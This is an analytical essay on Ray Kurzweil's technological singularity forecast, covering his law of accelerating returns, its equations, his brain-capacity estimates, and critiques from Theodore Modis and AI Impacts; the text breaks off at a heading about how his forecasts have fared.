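# Kurzweil's technological singularity and the objections to its view of mind and reason

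## What does Kurzweil predict?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technology changes so fast that life afterwards bears little resemblance to life before. Writers have used the term for different events. The best-known version belongs to Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor of text recognition, speech recognition and music synthesis systems who is now a researcher at Google. He predicts that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and that people will then join their brains to machine intelligence, multiplying human intelligence at least a millionfold by about 2045. He calls this merger, and the upheaval it brings, the Singularity.

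Kurzweil came to the subject as a businessman. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he explained that most inventors fail because the market isn't ready for them, even when the invention works. To time his own products, he began to chart how fast different technologies were improving, and he later developed a theory of history from those charts.

Kurzweil's usual definition comes from his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which describes the Singularity as technological change "so rapid and so profound" that it is "a rupture in the fabric of human history". In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defined it as a future period in which the pace of change transforms human life irreversibly. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he uses the word for the moment when people merge with AI and gain millions of times the computing power that biology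 gave them. In *The Prophet*, a New Republic reviewer found the idea "somewhat hard to pin down by design". That is a little harsh, because the definitions fit together if the merger causes the rapid change. People would join with machines, technology would then change faster than unaided people can follow, and the Singularity would be the period in which this happens, around 2045. Sam Altman of OpenAI and other executives announced in 2026 that the singularity had already arrived, but they can't have meant Kurzweil's, which requires people to have merged with machines.

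### The chain of claims

The prediction is easiest to judge as a series of separate claims.

1. Computing gets exponentially cheaper. An exponential quantity multiplies by a fixed factor in each period, where a linear one adds a fixed amount. Kurzweil counts the calculations per second (cps) that 1,000 dollars will buy. He thinks this figure shows double exponential growth, meaning that the rate of growth itself grows exponentially: by his count it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He explains the trend by what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, technology included, speed up exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next.

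2. Hardware matches the brain. Kurzweil puts the brain's capacity at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> cps. In 2001 he expected supercomputers to reach that figure by 2010 and a 1,000-dollar machine to reach it around 2023. By about 2049, the same 1,000 dollars would buy the capacity of ten billion brains, his round number for the whole human race.

3. Researchers copy the brain's methods. Kurzweil grants that raw capacity is "necessary but not sufficient", because a fast computer with the wrong software is only a fast computer. The software is to come from reverse engineering: scan brains in ever finer detail, work out how each region does its job, then rebuild those methods in faster circuits. In 2005 he counted working models of a couple of dozen regions out of several hundred, and expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. In an interview, WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*,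 he gave 2029 as the year by which the reverse engineering would be finished.

4. Machines reach human level by 2029. His yardstick is the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people conversing with it by text can't tell it from a person. He has a bet on the outcome with Mitch Kapor, under rules the two of them wrote to be harder than most versions. Kurzweil doesn't expect machines to pause at the human level. One computer can copy what another has learned in seconds, while a person who wants to know French has to learn it, and by the time a program passes the test he thinks it will have to hide how good it is at mathematics.

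5. People join their brains to machines in the 2030s. The means he described in 2001 is the nanobot, a robot the size of a blood cell or smaller. Billions of nanobots would travel through the capillaries of the brain, exchange signals with nearby neurons, and talk to one another and to outside computers by wireless. They would first scan the brain, then feed it virtual reality, then add new connections to it. In the 2024 version the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that Kurzweil associates with abstract thought, connect to computers in the cloud.

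6. Intelligence multiplies. The machine part of a person's mind keeps doubling and the biological part doesn't, so the machine part soon does nearly all the thinking. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that minds will expand "many millions-fold by 2045". In Time's *10 Questions for Ray Kurzweil* he had promised a billionfold by the 2040s. The gap between those figures could be as much as a factor of a thousand, which sounds enormous, but at one doubling a year it is only ten years of growth.

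Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, adds that nanorobots will overcome pollution and poverty and greatly lengthen human life. He promises these as consequences of the chain, which could hold without them.

### Very fast, but not infinite

Kurzweil took the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics. In the function y = 1/x, for example, y grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value when x is zero. Physicists use the same word for the centre of a black hole, where density appears to become infinite. In Kurzweil's case, according to the critical book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), "the function is the rate of progress itself". The word misleads people because the analogy, taken literally, implies that progress will become infinite one day in 2045.

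Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that growth rates would stay finite, "albeit extraordinarily large", and would only look like a break to people with present-day minds. He has never claimed that growth would become infinite, and exponential and double exponential curves both have a finite value at every date. In 2024 he called the word "singularity" a metaphor. He compares the singularity to the horizon of a black hole, the boundary that an outsider can't see past, and adds that people will improve their own minds quickly enough to adapt as they cross it. On this account, the break exists only for people who don't improve their minds in this way.

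Kurzweil's date of 2045 has to come from a judgement about how much machine intelligence is enough to count as a rupture, because an exponential curve has no special point that would mark the year. The function 1/x does have one, at x = 0, where its value grows without limit.

### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than Kurzweil's use of it. Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in the 1950s with his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, about how accelerating technology seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Kurzweil treats this as the first reference to the Singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who did more than anyone before Kurzweil to spread the term, was more careful. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) observed that von Neumann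 still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman minds.

The idea of superhuman minds came from the statistician I. J. Good, in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Kurzweil quotes this passage in *The Six Epochs* but leaves out the condition about control.

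Vinge put the two ideas together. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". Ten years later he told a NASA symposium that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Superhuman intelligence is essential to Vinge's idea of the Singularity. He thought people would simply get a glut of technical riches without it, but predicted that once it exists "the human era will be ended", possibly by physical extinction. He warned that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

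Vinge foresaw a merger of humans and machines before Kurzweil did, although people often credit Kurzweil with the idea and Vinge only with foreseeing rival machines. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become aware, networks that become aware along with their users, interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and improvements to the biological brain. He thought amplifying human minds was very likely easier than building artificial ones, because in humans evolution has already solved the hardest problems.

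Kurzweil differs from Good and Vinge in how he expects things to turn out. Like Good, he predicts an explosion in which machines improve their own designs in a cycle that unaided people can't follow, but he expects people to be part of that cycle. "Future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", he writes in *The Six Epochs*. He also thinks we can say a fair amount about life after the singularity, whereas Vinge thought that our models must be discarded. The contrast with Good is smaller than it looks, because people who decline to merge with machines are left far behind in Kurzweil's future too. But he expects the superior minds to treat these people kindly and act as their devoted servants, able to satisfy every biological need with a trivial fraction of their attention.

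### Six epochs, five books

Kurzweil places these predictions in a history of the universe, which he tells as a history of information. New structures for storing and processing information arise in each of its six epochs, and each epoch uses the methods of the one before to create the next.

| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms and molecules |
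| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons |
| 4. Technology | Designs of hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Human and machine thinking combined |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere, reorganised to compute |

Kurzweil argues that the major steps in evolution and technology come faster and faster. On his chart of milestones, two billion years separate the origin of life from complex cells, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. Evolution added about a cubic inch of brain to the most advanced mammals every hundred thousand years, while by 2024 he estimated that the price-performance of computing was doubling about every sixteen months.

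In 2024, Kurzweil said that humans are still in the fourth epoch and will enter the fifth when a machine passes the Turing test, which he expects in 2029. This does not fit easily with his earlier statement that the Singularity begins with the fifth epoch, because the Singularity would then begin in 2029. The most natural reading is that it begins in 2029 and becomes overwhelming in 2045.

The scheme presents the merger as the next step in a sequence that began with atoms. This makes it seem more like a natural development that would happen anyway than a product that companies might fail to build. Kurzweil calls the sixth epoch "the destiny of the universe". A reader can reject that claim and still accept the forecasts for 2029 and 2045, which depend on much more recent history.

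He developed these ideas over five books:

- *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) ended with the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. Kurzweil later admitted that he had found it hard to see past that point.
- *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) set out the law of accelerating returns and the forecast of a passed Turing test by 2029. The publisher's summary, Penguin Random House's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, adds two claims that recur in his later work: information will enter the brain along direct neural pathways, and when machines claim to be conscious, people will believe them.
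- *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) added the date of 2045 and the six epochs.
- *How to Create a Mind* (2012) presented the neocortex as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. The proposal to connect it to the cloud also goes back to this book, according to the blogger Daniel S. Smith.
- *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) restated the case after the arrival of large language models and kept both dates.

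### What the chain assumes

Some of the claims in the chain are about engineering, and others are about what a mind is. An objection may refute one claim without affecting another, so it helps to know what each claim assumes.

Materialism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. For a functionalist, pain is the state that damage causes and that causes wincing and avoidance, so anything with such a state is in pain, whether it has neurons or silicon chips. Functionalism leads naturally to substrate independence, the claim that the same mind could run on different materials.

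Materialism doesn't imply functionalism. A magnet is entirely physical, yet a wooden copy with exactly the same shape won't pick up a nail. Someone can believe that minds are entirely physical and suspect that, like magnets, they depend on the material they are made of.

Critics also accuse Kurzweil of making what they call the rationalist assumption, which is that thinking is the processing of explicit information, the kind one could write down, and that enough of this processing will solve most problems. The first claim fits Kurzweil imperfectly. He describes the brain as a massively parallel recogniser of patterns, in which the chaotic firing of neurons settles into a stable answer, and this is very different from reasoning by explicit rules. But he does believe that what neurons do is information processing, and that a machine can do it too. He wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*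 that a principal assumption behind the Singularity is the ability of nonbiological systems to emulate "the richness, subtlety, and depth of human thinking".

Kurzweil's predictions of cheaper computing and brain-scale hardware don't depend on this philosophy, at least in the short run. They rest on measured trends and an estimate of what neurons do, and someone who believes in immaterial souls can accept both.

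Copying the brain's methods raises philosophical questions. If part of the mind isn't physical, a scan will miss it at any resolution. If thinking depends on something besides information processing, such as a living body with its own needs, even a perfect copy of the circuitry may leave out what made the brain intelligent.

Kurzweil's 2029 prediction does not depend on functionalism. The Turing test measures behaviour, so a machine with no inner experience could pass it and Kurzweil would still win his bet. Functionalism is needed only for the further claim that a machine that passes has a mind. Kurzweil keeps the two questions separate. He holds that no objective test can settle whether something is conscious, and he describes his expectation that people will accept the machines' claims to be conscious as "a political prediction, not a philosophical argument".

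The merger makes that separation harder to maintain. If nearly all of a person's thinking happens in the cloud, it matters to that person whether computers there can support experience and whether the enlarged mind is still the same person. On the question of identity, Kurzweil relies on patternism, his view that a person is a lasting pattern and not the particular matter that carries it. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he calls himself a "patternist", someone who takes patterns of information to be the fundamental reality.

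The last claim, that multiplied intelligence will rupture history, depends on the assumption about progress. Kurzweil argues for it by asking what a thousand scientists could do if each were a thousand times more intelligent than today's and worked a thousand times faster. He says a year would be like a millennium for them, and once they were a million times faster, an hour would yield a century of progress. The arithmetic is right, since a million hours is about 114 years. But he converts thinking time directly into progress, without allowing for the time it takes to run experiments or build factories. Someone could accept materialism, functionalism and the 2029 forecast and still reject that conversion.

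In the long run, even the hardware trend depends on the assumption about mind. In 1993, Vinge considered what would follow if the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose, who both argued against thinking machines, were right. He thought the hardware curves would level off, because chips would become too complex for people to design and no machine could take over the work. Kurzweil relies on machines taking over that work to keep the trend going. When critics objected that change can't go on accelerating once it outruns human designers, he replied that nonbiological intelligence would by then be doing the designing.

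## How does he get from computing trends to 2045?

Kurzweil takes a curve of how much computation 1,000 dollars has bought at different times and extends it into the future. He arrives at 2045 by estimating when machine computation will reach the amount he thinks would transform human life. This assumes that the growth will continue, which he expects because of the law of accelerating returns.

The law describes two feedback loops. In one, each stage supplies the tools for the next. Engineers design new computers on existing ones. In biology, according to Kurzweil, DNA gave evolution a way to record the results of its experiments, and the basic animal body plans allowed new organs to evolve more quickly. In the other loop, people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, and some of that spending pays for further improvement.

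### The equations

An appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns the two loops into mathematics. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, W the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t time. Kurzweil assumes that

V = c<sub>1</sub>W

dW/dt = c<sub>2</sub>V

The constant c<sub>1</sub> is the computing power that each unit of knowledge provides. The expression dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows, and c<sub>2</sub> is the new knowledge that each unit of computing power yields per year. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub>W. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so

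W = W<sub>0</sub> e<sup>c<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub>t</sup>

where W<sub>0</sub> is the knowledge at the start and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

Money comes in as N, the resources that people devote to computation. Kurzweil assumes that these grow exponentially too, N = c<sub>3</sub>e<sup>c<sub>4</sub>t</sup>, where c<sub>3</sub> is spending at the start and c<sub>4</sub> is its growth rate. Knowledge now grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by spending:

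dW/dt = c<sub>2</sub>NV = c<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub>c<sub>3</sub> e<sup>c<sub>4</sub>t</sup> W

Dividing both sides by W and adding up the growth from time 0 to time t gives

W = W<sub>0</sub> exp[(c<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub>c<sub>3</sub>/c<sub>4</sub>)(e<sup>c<sub>4</sub>t</sup> − 1)]

where exp[x] means e<sup>x</sup>. This is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent contains another exponential. Since V is proportional to W, computing power follows the same path. (The 2001 essay prints a different formula, which simplifies to an exponential of t<sup>2</sup>. That grows faster than an ordinary exponential but slower than a double one, so the later version is a correction.)

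Kurzweil also considers stronger feedback. If dW/dt is proportional to W<sup>2</sup>, or to any power of W above 1, then W becomes infinite at a definite date, which would be a singularity in the mathematical sense. He rejects these equations because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because a double exponential matches the trends so far. But the result depends heavily on the power of W. With spending held constant, W grows exponentially if the power is exactly 1, as in Kurzweil's model, and more slowly than that if the power is below 1.

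Kurzweil calls his assumptions conservative because innovations multiply one another's effects. If a better circuit design and a better algorithm each double a computer's speed, together they quadruple it. This is a fair defence of the first equation, which gives the computing power that a given amount of knowledge provides. It doesn't support the second, in which a unit of computing power always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much engineers have already discovered.

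### The fitted curve

The model doesn't supply values for its constants, so Kurzweil fitted a formula to data on twentieth-century machines:

cps per 1,000 dollars = 10<sup>6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11</sup>

Here (year − 1900)/100 is the number of centuries since 1900, so 3.4 raised to that power grows 3.4-fold each century. Multiplying the result by 6 and subtracting 11 gives the exponent of ten. For 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so $1,000 bought a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second, or roughly one calculation a day. For 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations per second.

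| Year | cps per 1,000 dollars | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 11 months |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 8 months |

The formula reproduces Kurzweil's dates well, including 2023 for one brain's worth of computing at 1,000 dollars, but it conflicts with his explanation of the trend. In his model the growth rate of W is c<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub>N, so it should rise in proportion to spending. In the opening chapter of his 2005 book, on The Kurzweil Library's site, he describes the computer industry of the 1940s as a handful of projects and puts the industry's revenue at the time of writing above a trillion dollars. Even if spending had risen only a thousandfold,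 which is a very cautious assumption, the growth rate should also have risen a thousandfold. In his fitted formula it only doubled between 1945 and 2005.

Diminishing returns would explain the gap. Suppose each discovery makes the next one a little harder, so that knowledge grows in proportion to N × W<sup>1−b</sup>, where b is some number above 0. Kurzweil's model is the special case in which b is 0. Writing k for the product of the constants, the equation becomes

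dW/dt = k e<sup>c<sub>4</sub>t</sup> W<sup>1−b</sup>

and its solution is

W<sup>b</sup> = W<sub>0</sub><sup>b</sup> + (bk/c<sub>4</sub>)(e<sup>c<sub>4</sub>t</sup> − 1)

After enough time, the term with e<sup>c<sub>4</sub>t</sup> becomes much larger than the others, and W grows as a single exponential, in proportion to e<sup>(c<sub>4</sub>/b)t</sup>. This eventually happens for any b above 0, although with a very small b, growth can look like a double exponential for a long time. The doubling time of W approaches b times the doubling time of spending. If spending stops growing, W's growth eventually stops being exponential at all.

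Kurzweil's own figures imply that b is about a quarter, because the growth rate only doubled while spending rose a thousandfold and price-performance rose nearly 200 billionfold. A larger rise in spending would imply a larger b. The estimate is rough because industry revenue is an imperfect measure of the resources that improve computers. But it agrees with separate evidence that research gets harder as it advances, and it suggests that the second exponential, which is a large part of why Kurzweil's date is as early as 2045, doesn't have the cause he gives.

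### How much computation is a brain?

In 2001, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second (cps) by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. In 2005, he estimated that reproducing what each brain region does would take about 10<sup>16</sup> cps, the figure he uses for his predicted dates, and that simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take about 10<sup>19</sup> cps.

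Kurzweil had some evidence that imitating what a brain region does can take much less computation than copying its neurons. The engineer Lloyd Watts had built a working software model of a large part of the human hearing system, and Kurzweil reported that efficient simulations like this one need about a thousandth of the computation that the neurons could in theory perform. Whether the same reduction applies to the regions that people use for planning or language is a guess, since nobody had comparable models of them.

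Kurzweil thinks errors in estimating the brain's complexity hardly matter. He was answering Roger Penrose, who suggested that structures inside neurons do their own computing. Kurzweil wrote that even if these structures made each neuron a thousand times more complex, the delay would be only about 9 years. A factor of a million would mean a delay of 17 years, and a factor of a billion about 24.

These numbers follow from his formula. A factor of a thousand is ten doublings, and from the early 2020s on, computing doubles in less than a year under the formula. If the doubling time stays constant instead, the delays are much longer. The middle column below uses the sixteen-month doubling time that Kurzweil gave in 2024, and the last column uses two and a half years.

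| Underestimate of the brain | Kurzweil's delay | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 9 years | 13 years | 25 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 17 years | 27 years | 50 years |
| 1,000,000,000-fold | 24 years | 40 years | 75 years |

So the claim that the brain's complexity hardly matters depends on double-exponential growth. Without that growth, a mistake about neurons could shift the arrival of brain-scale hardware by a generation.

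### Where 2045 comes from

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by a research group that studies the future of AI, reconstructs how Kurzweil reached the date in his 2005 book. He expected the world to spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computation by 2030. Once 1,000 dollars buys 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second (cps), a trillion dollars buys 10<sup>26</sup> cps, his figure for all living human brains together. He expected this in the early 2030s, but he didn't count it as the Singularity because human intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s he expected 1,000 dollars alone to buy 10<sup>26</sup> cps. He placed the Singularity then, when a year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of the human race.

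This doesn't quite match his appendix, which reaches 10<sup>26</sup> cps for 1,000 dollars in 2049. For 2045 the formula gives about a fortieth of that, so a trillion dollars would buy 24 million times humanity's capacity instead of a billion times. If a billion times would transform the world, 24 million times very likely would too.

The date depends heavily on the threshold chosen. By Kurzweil's formula, with spending at a trillion dollars a year, new machines would match all human brains in 2026 and exceed them a thousandfold in 2034, a millionfold in 2042 and a billionfold late in 2048. AI Impacts also questions his choice of threshold. It grants that a billionfold might serve as an upper bound, by which point something disruptive should have happened, but says Kurzweil gives no clear reason why the events of the early 2030s wouldn't be disruptive enough.

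AI Impacts also finds smaller gaps. Kurzweil counts the machines built in a year, but a comparison with living brains should count all the machines in use. That probably makes little difference if computers last only a few years. The timing of the software matters more. Kurzweil argues that it will arrive along with the hardware because the resolution of brain scanning and the volume of brain data both double about every year. AI Impacts points out that this shows progress is fast in some sense, but not how many years the work will take. Scans can double in sharpness every year while neuroscientists come to understand little more about the brain.

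### What has happened to prices since

In Science Friday's interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil updated his price chart. He said that, in constant dollars, one dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion on the latest machine. He called this a 75-quadrillionfold increase, but the two figures give 19 quadrillion. The larger increase would require about 525 billion calculations per second per dollar.

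On his stated figure, 1,000 dollars bought 1.35 × 10<sup>14</sup> cps in 2023. The old formula gives about 80 times as much. Even if the 75-quadrillionfold increase is correct, the formula's result was 20 times too high. Inflation since 2001 explains less than a factor of two of that gap.

Part of the gap may come from what Kurzweil counts as a calculation. In his 2001 essay, he assumed "neural net connection calculations" for the data from 2000 on. These are the simple sums that update a connection in a network of artificial neurons. He put them at least 100 times cheaper than the calculations of an ordinary processor such as a Pentium, and thought the switch was worth about six years. His forecast for 2023 was about right if the 135 billion are ordinary calculations, but far too high if they are neural net calculations. The second reading is more likely, because the newest machines on updated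 versions of his chart are graphics processors, which companies buy in huge numbers to run neural networks.

The shape of the curve has changed too. In 2001 Kurzweil reported that he had plotted 49 machines on a logarithmic graph and found a line that curved upwards, which he took as evidence of double exponential growth. In 2024 he told Science Friday that the graph is "an absolutely straight line", which means single exponential growth. His endpoints for 1939 and 2024 imply a doubling roughly every year and a half. The model with diminishing returns predicts a straight line, but spending that grew more slowly than he assumed could also have straightened the curve.

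If the computing power that 1,000 dollars buys kept doubling every sixteen to nineteen months from its 2024 level, it would not reach the old threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> cps until between the mid-2070s and the mid-2080s. Kurzweil nevertheless told Science Friday that he was sticking with 2045.

He can defend the date only with different numbers. In the same interview he put human ability at about a trillion (10<sup>12</sup>) cps, a ten-thousandth of his main 2005 figure of 10<sup>16</sup>. A question-and-answer page for the 2005 book had already mentioned estimates of 10<sup>14</sup> cps. By 2024 he was also describing the Singularity as an expansion of each person's mind by millions of times. A million brains at 10<sup>12</sup> cps come to 10<sup>18</sup> cps, and the straight line reaches that for 1,000 dollars in the early 2040s. At 10<sup>16</sup> cps per brain, the total is 10<sup>22</sup>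 cps, which the line reaches in about 2060.

The lower estimate, however, is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI. If a trillion cps is enough for a human mind, the necessary hardware cost less than eight dollars in 2024. Kurzweil said that he had expected to reach a trillion in 2029 and that the trend was right on track, which is consistent if he meant a trillion cps per dollar. But he gave no reason why human-level AI should have to wait until the hardware costs only a dollar.

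### Can the growth continue?

Exponential growth in the physical world usually stops when a resource runs out. Rabbits that reach a new continent, for example, multiply until they have eaten the food, and then their numbers level off. Their growth follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply and flattens. Kurzweil accepts that every particular technology follows an S-curve too. He considered Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to be one of these curves and expected it to end by 2019.

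He replies that a new technology, which he calls a paradigm, takes over each time an old one reaches its limit. Computing has had five: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Each slowed in turn, while the price of a calculation kept falling. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, and thought that the ultimate limits of matter and energy would not constrain computing this century.

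The best-known critic of this reply is Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a forecasting consultant. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from the logistic equation, the simplest mathematical S-curve:

X(t) = M/(1 + e<sup>−a(t − t<sub>0</sub>)</sup>)

X is whatever is growing, M is its ceiling, a sets the steepness, and t<sub>0</sub> is the midpoint, when X has reached half of M. The growth rate depends on how large X already is and how far it is below M. At first X is far below M, and the curve is almost exactly exponential. When X has reached 13 per cent of M, the matching exponential is only 15 per cent higher. Data from the early part of an S-curve therefore look like support for an exponential.

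Modis also denies that a succession of S-curves can go on forever. He argues that small S-curves join into a larger one, which also flattens. Italian railways, for example, spread in three waves that together formed one large S-curve. He also objects to Kurzweil's statement that technology is now approaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes explosive, because an exponential has no knee. It is a straight line on a logarithmic graph, and on an ordinary graph the position of the apparent bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis.

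Modis is right about the knee, and right that growth has to stop somewhere, but his estimate of where has held up badly. He assumed that a trend begins to seriously affect society when it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling, and concluded that trends at Kurzweil's knee could grow at most 14-fold more. Kurzweil placed the knee around 2005. If the price-performance of computing has doubled every year and a half since then, it had risen several thousandfold by 2024.

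Modis expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. The Intel processor he was considering had about three billion, and large processors now have more than a hundred billion. He also thought that internet use had peaked at 72 per cent of Americans and would stall at a third of people outside the United States and Europe, but it has gone far past both figures. Ceilings are generally hard to estimate from early data. When Modis tested this using world population, he found an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent either way, and for transistors he had set the date of the ceiling himself.

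The main disagreement is about when the larger curve bends. Kurzweil can point to four successful shifts between paradigms, which are decent evidence that engineers find ways round obstacles. They don't show that a replacement will always be ready on time, and distant physical limits don't help if nobody can find an affordable way to approach them. Spending has a nearer limit, because if it grows faster than the economy for long enough, it will absorb the whole economy. In Kurzweil's equations, holding spending (N) constant leaves only a single exponential. He could answer that better computers will make the economy grow faster, but then the forecast relies on the transformation it is supposed to predict.

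*review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, a LessWrong post, calls the book a wake-up call for people who aren't used to exponential change, but raises the suspicion that Kurzweil picked the technologies that suit him and left out those that don't fit his law. One of his own charts supports the suspicion, since microprocessor clock speed stopped rising exponentially at about the time the book appeared. Kurzweil could reply that total computing power is the better measure, because designers went on to put several processors on one chip. That is a good answer for computing, but it doesn't show that medicine, energy or transport will follow the same course. For those he relies on a further prediction, that everything important will eventually become information technology.

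### Counting milestones

The price data on computing cover only a little over a century, so to show that acceleration is a law of evolution, Kurzweil relies on his chart of milestones. It plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened. When both scales are logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line.

One objection is that Kurzweil chose the events himself. He replies that the choice doesn't matter, because fifteen different lists, including Carl Sagan's and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s, show the same acceleration. This deals with the suspicion that he rigged his own list, but all the compilers might still share a bias, such as knowing more about recent events and dividing them more finely.

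Two gaps on his chart show how such a bias would work. Complex cells appeared two billion years after the origin of life, about halfway through the four billion years from then to the present. The web appeared 14 years after the personal computer, about halfway through the 29 years between the personal computer and the book. If every gap is half the distance to the present, the gaps must shrink to nothing at the present, whatever year the chart is drawn. Someone who drew the chart in 1900 from a list with the same bias would have seen history speeding up towards a climax in 1900. Technological change has sped up since the Stone Age, but a chart like this can't show that it is about to become explosive.

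Kurzweil used a set of 28 milestones that Modis had compiled by grouping events from many lists, but Modis drew the opposite conclusion from them. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) explains that he treated all 28 as equally important and defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The added complexity is therefore ΔC = I/ΔT, where I is the importance and ΔT is the time until the next milestone, so milestones that come closer together must each add more complexity.

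An exponential and a logistic curve fitted Modis's data about equally well, except at the most recent point, where the exponential was too high. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the logistic predicted one in 2033 and another in 2078. Modis saw nothing on the scale of the internet or nuclear energy in the intervening years and counted this against Kurzweil.

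In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) accepts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. It came ten years earlier than he had forecast and fourteen years later than the date from the exponential, which was still four milestones short. The exponential did worse, but that result depends on what Modis counts as a milestone, and he admits that the choice is subjective. His new data combine three older lists, one of which he helped to write, with 25 events from ChatGPT and suggestions from a few scientists, and his error bars leave out systematic bias. The new fit puts the next milestone around 2050, whereas the old fit put the second of its two at 2078. Because adding one event can shift the forecast by almost three decades, the method can't settle whether history is speeding up or slowing down.

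Modis also complains more broadly, first in *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2005), that Kurzweil neglects precise definitions, careful checking of data and estimates of uncertainty. The criticism about uncertainty is plainly true of the fitted formula, which Kurzweil extends from 2000 to 2049, over about seventeen powers of ten, without a margin of error.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most famous statement of the law is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. *Machines of Loving Grace* explains that people after the Singularity would therefore look back on present society as we look back on the Ice Age.

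The figure comes from assuming that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, the first equals 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. Counting the growth continuously gives about 14,800. By the first method, the whole twentieth century equals about 20 years.

The historian's appendix *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* tries to show that this leads to absurdity. Kurzweil says that the world will make another 20 years of progress in fourteen years, and then the same again in seven. The appendix continues the halving for fifteen steps and arrives, within three decades, at a whole twentieth century of change in a single working day. But a rate that doubles every decade doesn't imply that the intervals keep halving. If the rate grows continuously, the intervals are 12.5 years, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4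 and so on, shrinking more and more slowly. Kurzweil's two rounded numbers make the mistake easy, but his theory doesn't imply the absurd result.

A better objection is that progress, unlike computing, has no unit. Anyone can look up the price of computing and find that the formula was wrong. Measuring a "year of progress at the rate of 2000" would require a common scale for adding up and comparing inventions as different as penicillin, the jet engine and the smartphone, and nobody has one. The claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade is based on the milestone charts, so it has the same problems they do.

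Readers can judge the claim against progress since 2000. Kurzweil held that the years from 2000 to 2014 would match the achievements of the whole twentieth century, and that a full century's worth of progress would take only 25 years. Together, these imply five twentieth centuries' worth of progress between 2000 and 2025. The twentieth century brought aircraft, antibiotics, nuclear power, the computer and electricity in most homes. Income is a crude measure of progress, but Kurzweil uses it himself. He told Science Friday that American income per person had risen tenfold in a hundred years. It has not doubled since 2000. He has long argued that official statistics miss improvements in quality, and in 2001 he put the error at one percentage point a year or more. An error of one point a year would add less than a third to measured income over 25 years.

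## How have his forecasts fared?

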